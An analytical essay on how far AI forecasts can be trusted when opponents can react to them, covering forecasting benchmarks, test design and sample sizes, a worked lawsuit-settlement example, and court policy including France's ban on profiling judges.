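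The 2026 results don't contradict this. They show parity rather than a bot lead, and the spring FutureEval range makes a lead of more than about 2.4 points unlikely for that season. If people are near the limit, the bots' scores should rise until they reach the professionals' and then level off. The spring and summer 2026 scores fit that pattern, but they also fit a steady rise that is about to take the bots past the professionals, and the summer range is too wide to tell which is right. Metaculus extrapolated, in May 2026 or earlier, that its simplest bots would overtake the professionals around June 2027.

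The tests also don't closely match the prediction. FutureEval mixes geopolitics with business, science and sport, and doesn't report geopolitics separately. Professionals can use AI for research, so the human team's forecasts may partly reflect AI's work. The result also depends on which people the AI has to beat. *AI and Its Consequences* asks whether, by the end of November 2026, AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI, which is an easier standard than beating a team with tools. In the summer comparison, the top bot finished ahead of six of the ten professionals, so on general questions AI may already meet the easier standard but not the harder one.

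Even if AI forecasters match human forecasters or later overtake them, that would not show how well AI can handle opponents. The limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from chance, which is the same for every forecaster. An opponent who reads the forecast adds a different kind of error, which could be larger for an AI system that anyone can buy and study than for a team of people working in private.

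### Designing a better test

A better test would start by recording every forecast before the event, at the same hour for all forecasters. Testing on past events is easier, but the model may already know the outcome, and asking it to ignore what it knows is a poor remedy. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models that pretended not to know an outcome differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. A shared deadline also matters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) records forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, but the forecasts have different dates, so some forecasters had more news to go on.

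If reading a forecast could change the outcome, the tester should seal the forecast. She can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that contains it, which keeps the forecast secret but lets anyone check later that nobody has altered it.

Before anyone forecasts, two people independently sort the questions by who could change the result:

| Who can change it | Example | Skill it mainly tests |
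|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only a large crowd | Whether next July is the warmest on record | Using data and trends |
| A few people who don't mind being predictable | The Federal Reserve's next interest rate | Reading signals |
| A few people who gain from surprise | Whether an army attacks before a ceasefire ends | Anticipating countermoves |

Some questions will be hard to classify, and the sorters may disagree about them. For example, OpenAI might want to keep the date of its filing secret without caring whether forecasters guess it. The sorters should record their disagreements before the results are known, or they will be tempted to call an outcome surprising because the AI missed it.

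The AI should then be compared with a separate baseline in each group, which always forecasts that group's base rate. Suppose 20% of the events that nobody controls happen, and 50% of those that a few people control. The baseline's Brier score would be 0.16 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. If the AI scores 0.12 and 0.20, it has cut the baseline's error by 25% in the first group and 20% in the second. Most of its skill has therefore carried over to people's decisions, although the raw scores make it look much worse at predicting them. Where a market price exists, it should be a baseline too, and the forecasters shouldn't see it unless the tester wants to measure what they add to it.

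The hardest part of the test is a round in which opponents see the forecasts. Armies will not take part, but small disputes over real money can stand in for large ones. For example, pairs of volunteers could bargain over a used car while an AI forecasts whether each pair will agree within an hour. In a random half of the pairs, one bargainer would see the forecast and earn a bonus if the outcome it rated less likely happened. The tester would tell the AI which pairs these are, so that it could allow for the bargainer's reaction.

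Suppose the AI forecasts an 80% chance of a deal for every pair. If 80% of the pairs with sealed forecasts reach a deal, its Brier score for them is 0.16. If only 60% of the other pairs reach a deal, its score for them is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Human forecasters should be tested under the same two conditions, because nobody may be able to beat 0.25 against a determined opponent. The opponents also need several rounds of practice, since the programs that beat KataGo lost many games before they found its weakness.

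### How many questions it takes

The number of questions depends on how large a gap the tester wants to detect and on how much the gap varies from one question to the next:

n ≈ 7.85 × (s/d)²

Here d is the true average gap between two forecasters and s is the standard deviation of the gap across questions. The constant 7.85 is the value for an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. FutureEval's spring range, from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, implies that s is about 18 points.

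| True gap in points | If professionals give the result 70%, bots give it | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 68.6% | 640 | 6 |
| 1 | 69.3% | 2,500 | 26 |
| 0.26 | 69.8% | 38,000 | 380 |

At three seasons a year, it would therefore take more than a century to confirm a lead as small as the one the professionals had in summer 2026, and few clients would care about a gap that small.

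Testing whether skill carries over to strategic outcomes takes more questions, because the tester has to compare two gaps between bots and professionals, each with its own uncertainty. If bots do five points worse relative to professionals on strategic questions than on other questions, detecting that difference takes about 200 questions of each kind, or just over four seasons if half the questions are strategic.

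Those figures assume independent questions. Four questions about the same ceasefire aren't independent, because one general's decision may settle all of them. If the results within each set of four have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many questions, or 1,000 instead of 400. Asking about many separate disputes is therefore better than asking many questions about a famous one.

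The bargaining round could be much smaller if opponents have a large effect. Detecting the rise in the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.28 would take about 80 pairs with sealed forecasts and 80 with visible ones. If seeing the forecast cut the share of deals only from 80% to 70%, the tester would need about 290 pairs of each kind.

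## Deciding how far to rely on the forecast

Testing a forecaster properly can take years, but someone who receives a settlement offer may have only a few weeks to answer it. She has to decide how much weight to give a forecast that nobody has tested on her opponent.

### A settlement offer

Suppose a defendant offers a claimant $500,000 to settle. A trial would cost her $100,000, and a model gives her a 70% chance of winning $1 million. Going to trial is therefore worth 0.7 × $1,000,000 − $100,000, or $600,000 on average, which is $100,000 more than the offer.

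But the defendant may find a move that cuts her chance to 20%, such as producing a witness nobody knew about. Trial would then be worth only $100,000. If m is the probability that he finds such a move, the value of trial is

(1 − m) × $600,000 + m × $100,000 = $600,000 − m × $500,000

This equals the offer when m is 0.2, so a 20% chance of the move removes the advantage of going to trial, even though she would still have a 60% chance of winning overall.

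That 60% is her break-even point, which she can calculate before consulting any model by adding her trial costs to the offer and dividing by the sum at stake. The forecast is only ten points higher. The case probabilities from Stiglitz's Supreme Court model differed from the observed frequencies by 9 points on average, and an overestimate of that size would leave her almost no margin. If the offer were only $300,000, the break-even point would be 40%, and trial would be the better choice unless the chance of the move was above 60%.

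She can also learn something about the defendant from his offer. If a trial would cost him $100,000 too, then by the reasoning behind Priest and Klein's inequality he would pay at most $300,000 once he had the move. His offer of $500,000 suggests that he puts her chance of winning at 40% or more and hasn't found the move yet. He could still find it later, or he may be paying extra to keep the dispute out of the newspapers.

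She might ask him to keep the offer open until the deadline for naming witnesses. If m is 0.2, she would then go to trial four times in five and take the $500,000 otherwise, for an average of $580,000. The extra time is worth up to $80,000 to her, but only if he promises it in writing, because he will want to withdraw the offer as soon as he finds the move.

### Counting a countermove twice

The 70% forecast comes from past cases, in which defendants also made countermoves. Suppose those defendants found a damaging countermove in 20% of cases, and claimants won only 20% of those. If claimants won 70% of all cases, they must have won 82.5% of the rest, since 0.8 × 82.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 70%. If this defendant is about as resourceful as the earlier ones, 70% is the right figure because it already includes the chance of a damaging countermove, and lowering it to 60% would count that chance twice.

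| Chance that this defendant finds the move | Her chance of winning | Value of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | $725,000 |
| 20%, as in past cases | 70% | $600,000 |
| 36% | 60% | $500,000 |
| 50% | 51.25% | $412,500 |

So she should prefer the offer only if she thinks the chance of the move is above 36%, nearly twice the usual rate. But if the defendant has missed the deadline for naming witnesses, he is less of a threat than the average defendant in the data, and 70% is too low.

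Defendants routinely file motions to dismiss, call expert witnesses and appeal, so the past win rate already reflects these moves. Adjusting the forecast is reasonable when something has changed since the model's data ended, such as a new statute, or when this defendant has an unusual reason to fight, such as a hundred similar claims pending. Court records rarely note which cases were decided by a surprise, so in practice the 20% estimate would have to come from a lawyer who has handled many similar cases.

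### When a forecast deserves more weight

Nobody appears to have tested a checklist for deciding when to trust forecasts of outcomes that people can deliberately change. The signs below are inferences from the evidence on courts, games and markets.

| What to check | Favours relying on the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds, under the same rules | A handful, or a rule that changed last year |
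| Cost of a countermove | Months of work or a large expense | A signature or a few spoken words |
| Timing | The deadline for most moves has passed | The opponent can still act after the client commits |
| Access to the forecast | Opponents can't see or reproduce it | Opponents can query the same model as often as they like |
| The client's exposure | Many small decisions | One decision that could ruin her |

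Some of these signs matter more than others. KataGo had an excellent record over a huge number of games, but its 99% forecasts still failed against an opponent that had practised against it. By contrast, a forecast based on a few dozen similar cases may be good enough once the evidence has closed and neither side can do anything more.

Investors are in a good position on the last point. Alexander describes FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and also uses them to pick shares. Its market-neutral portfolio balances bets on some shares rising against bets on others falling, so its profits don't depend on the market as a whole. One founder told Alexander that such a portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander accepts that this could be luck but believes it, partly because the same forecaster had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. An investor like this loses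 little if a company director's unexpected decision ruins one bet in 50, whereas the claimant has only one lawsuit.

An AI system that matches the best human forecasters can still make substantial errors. ForecastBench uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that went on to happen and 31.1% to every event that didn't. A client who hears that an AI forecaster is "superhuman" or nearly so may expect a score much closer to 100.

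### Planning for more than one outcome

The claimant will probably win at trial, and the defendant probably won't find his move. If she acts on the most likely outcome, she turns down the offer. She could instead look for a choice that turns out tolerably well whether or not he finds the move.

One possibility is a high-low agreement, in which the two sides go to trial but set a minimum and maximum payment beforehand. Suppose they agree on $300,000 if she loses and $800,000 if she wins. The table shows what she would receive after paying for the trial.

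| Choice | Average if he doesn't find the move | Average if he does | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Go to trial | $600,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Go to trial with a high-low agreement | $550,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

If the chance of the move is one in five, all three choices are worth $500,000 on average, so she can choose based on how much she could bear to lose. If the chance is lower, trial is worth the most on average, and if it is higher, the offer is.

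She may have no idea how likely the move is, especially if she can't think what it would be. She can then work out how much each choice could cost her compared with the one that turns out best. Going to trial could cost her $400,000 if he finds the move, accepting the offer could cost her $100,000 if he doesn't, and the high-low agreement could cost her $200,000. Accepting the offer therefore has the smallest worst-case regret.

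Caution costs money, though. An insurer with 500 such claims should usually choose the option with the highest average result, because its good and bad surprises will roughly cancel out. A claimant who is known to prefer safety will also get lower offers, since the defendant can guess she would accept $400,000 as well.

Harford argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable, as well as the number it produces, because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about the future in a structured way. This applies strongly to strategic outcomes, because a claimant who only buys a figure of 70% has not had to consider what the defendant might do, and doing so could change her decision.

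### Whether to show the forecast to the other side

Showing the other side a forecast can be profitable. Suppose the defendant thinks the claimant has a 40% chance of winning and offers $500,000, the most he is willing to pay at that estimate. If her 70% forecast moves his estimate halfway, to 55%, he will pay up to $650,000, which is more than trial is worth to her.

The reasoning behind the forecast may show him where his defence is weak while he still has time to repair it. She can reduce this risk by showing him the forecast after the deadline for new evidence but before either side has paid for a trial. She could also give him the number without the reasoning, but he would have less reason to believe it.

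When the opponent has nothing to gain from agreement, as in the two-warehouse game, showing him the forecast only helps him. But a public body may want people to react, and its warning can be useful even if it turns out to be inaccurate, as in the library example.

Keeping a forecast private may also protect it less than it used to. Blackman remarked on The Volokh Conspiracy that anyone can now get a good forecast from an AI agent, and that includes defendants. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost him $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

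If competing systems usually agree this closely, a defendant can approximate the claimant's forecast without seeing it. This is only an argument, and a single question about colds is weak support for it. Nobody involved in that question was hiding evidence, and sensible forecasters will all assign a low probability to an unlikely outcome. They may disagree more about a contested lawsuit.

The claimant should assume that the defendant knows any forecast based only on public information. He can also ask the model how her chances would change if he tried different defences, which makes him more likely to find a damaging move. She can still keep secret the private information behind her own forecast, such as an email that only she has seen, so she should guard that more carefully than the percentage.

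Shared access also changes what his offer means. If he has run the model and believes its 70%, he should be willing to pay up to $800,000 to avoid a trial. An offer of $500,000 then means that he is bargaining hard or has information that the model was not given.

### What courts gain and lose

Most of these calculations treat the courts as fixed, but widespread reliance on forecasts would change the flow of cases. Stiglitz finds the existing literature largely enthusiastic about this change, and he accepts that the benefits are real. People with weak claims may drop them, and others will settle and save the cost of a trial. Judges then have more time for cases in which the law is unclear, which would help an overloaded court like Mexico City's labour court.

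Forecasts could also prevent disputes. Suppose a firm can spend $20,000 on a safety measure or risk paying $100,000 to an injured customer who sues. If its managers think a court would hold it liable in only 10% of such cases, the expected cost is $10,000 and they skip the measure. A reliable forecast of 60% raises the expected cost to $60,000, so they buy the measure and prevent some injuries. As Stiglitz points out, a ruling on liability works as a policy only because people outside the case expect the same treatment.

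Experimental evidence suggests that forecasts encourage settlement, but the case that they improve compliance rests mainly on economic theory. The benefit may also be smallest in criminal procedure cases, where people need it most because they can lose their liberty, but where forecasts are least reliable. Stiglitz's model got 82% of its test cases right, and would have got 87% without the criminal procedure cases.

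The settlements that save the courts time also create the main drawback, because each one removes a possible ruling and the public explanation that other people could have relied on or challenged. Fewer rulings also mean less data. If a court used to decide 200 similar contract disputes a year and forecasts lead three-quarters of the parties to settle, only 50 rulings a year remain, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% doubles from about 7 percentage points to 14.

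Stiglitz thinks more settlement almost unavoidably leads to fewer rulings, and concludes that society is best off with some predictive ability but not the maximum. He doesn't estimate the best level. Losing half the rulings probably does little harm in a field with thousands of routine rulings on an old rule, but in a new field, such as liability for the actions of AI agents, the first ten rulings may matter more than the next thousand.

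### Judges who see the forecast

In the early years of FantasySCOTUS, Blackman, who ran it, used to joke to reporters that Justice Kennedy might check the league to see which way to vote. Chief Justice Roberts has raised a serious version of this idea, a worry about judges who have to rule against an algorithm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026) reports that he called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge" in the same interview.

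There is little evidence yet that judges defer to forecasts. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in surveys a majority of US federal judges say they use AI tools in some capacity, which could mean anything from summarising documents to drafting. In its example, an appeals judge wanted help with the meaning of a word. He asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed that he had used it.

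If judges started deferring to forecasts, the models' accuracy records would not show it. Suppose a model gives the defendant a 90% chance in each of 100 cases, and judges working without it would rule for the defendant in 80. If judges in 10 of the other 20 cases defer to the forecast, defendants win 90 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Its apparent accuracy would give the next judge a stronger reason to defer. A court could detect this by showing the forecast to judges in a random half of cases and comparing the rulings in the two halves, although litigants might reasonably object to being part of the experiment.

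Harford is also uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. For a court, this would most obviously be a problem when one of those companies is a party to the case.

### Information that courts can withhold

Courts produce most of the data these models need. Stiglitz proposes that courts adjust the flow of that data instead of regulating the models, and he discusses three things that courts control.

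| What the court controls | Current practice | Drawback of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| When parties learn who their judges are | About two months before argument in the D.C. Circuit, one month in the Eighth, the same morning in the Fourth | Fewer early settlements |
| Who wrote an opinion | Each judge could write separately in the House of Lords; the US Supreme Court leaves some decisions unsigned | The court may decide differently when it speaks as one body |
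| Whether judges publish dissents | They do in the US; they don't at the EU's Court of Justice, and didn't at Germany's constitutional court until 1971 | Losing arguments disappear from the record |

The timing of the announcement is the easiest to change, because court staff can do it without altering how judges work. Changing it would not help at the US Supreme Court, where the same nine justices normally hear every case. Banning dissents would remove perhaps the most useful input to a model, the votes of individual judges. It would also be a dramatic change for an American court and would deprive lawyers of material for new arguments. Justice Harlan dissented alone in *Plessy* in 1896, and the lawyers who fought segregation half a century later could draw on his opinion.

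Stiglitz rejects one effective way to make courts harder to predict, issuing unsigned decisions without reasons, because such decisions would not explain the law. Even the methods he accepts would take time to make sitting judges harder to predict, since models could still be trained on the signed opinions those judges have already published.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France left judges' names in published rulings, but since March 2019 it has been a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues proposed the wording in *Amendement N° 1425* (2018), with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. They wanted to prevent rankings of judges by, for example, how harsh they are or how often they side with women over men.

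The law forbids any reuse with the banned purpose or effect, although ABA Journal's headline *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* suggests that it covers only publication. It doesn't ban all naming of judges, despite Legal Futures' headline *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*. A company can still forecast French cases from their facts and the court's past rulings, as long as it doesn't use the judge's identity. That restriction could make its forecasts less accurate, since in Zambrano's study of French rulings on where children should live, models of individual judges did much better than a general model.

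Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) attributes the ban partly to a study that used machine learning to compare judges in asylum cases and found large differences between them. It objects that the wording also covers traditional legal scholarship, such as an article on how one judge interprets contracts. Publishing such comparisons can expose a judge to abuse, especially if people ignore differences between the cases. But if the differences between judges are real, an applicant's safety may depend on which judge she gets, and forbidding the comparison makes that harder to discover and correct.

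France has since debated hiding the names altogether. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group recommended almost unanimously that the free public database omit the names of judges, clerks and lawyers, partly because judges had been insulted and threatened on social media. The group would have kept the profiling ban and let businesses and researchers obtain fuller versions of the rulings under paid agreements. A litigant with a well-funded legal team could then have had a better forecast than an opponent who relied on the free database.

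An article in a criminal justice bill would have hidden court officials' names. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to prevent anyone from profiling the officials with generative AI. In June 2026 the deputies voted to delete the article. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N° 6*, argued that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, defended open court data as serving the public interest.

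Enforcing the 2019 ban is probably harder now than when it passed. A general-purpose language model trained on French rulings may learn a judge's habits without anyone intending it, and a lawyer can privately ask it about that judge. The ban also doesn't affect what experienced local lawyers know from years of appearing before the same judges. Their clients still benefit from that knowledge, while the ban takes away the cheapest substitute for people without such a lawyer.
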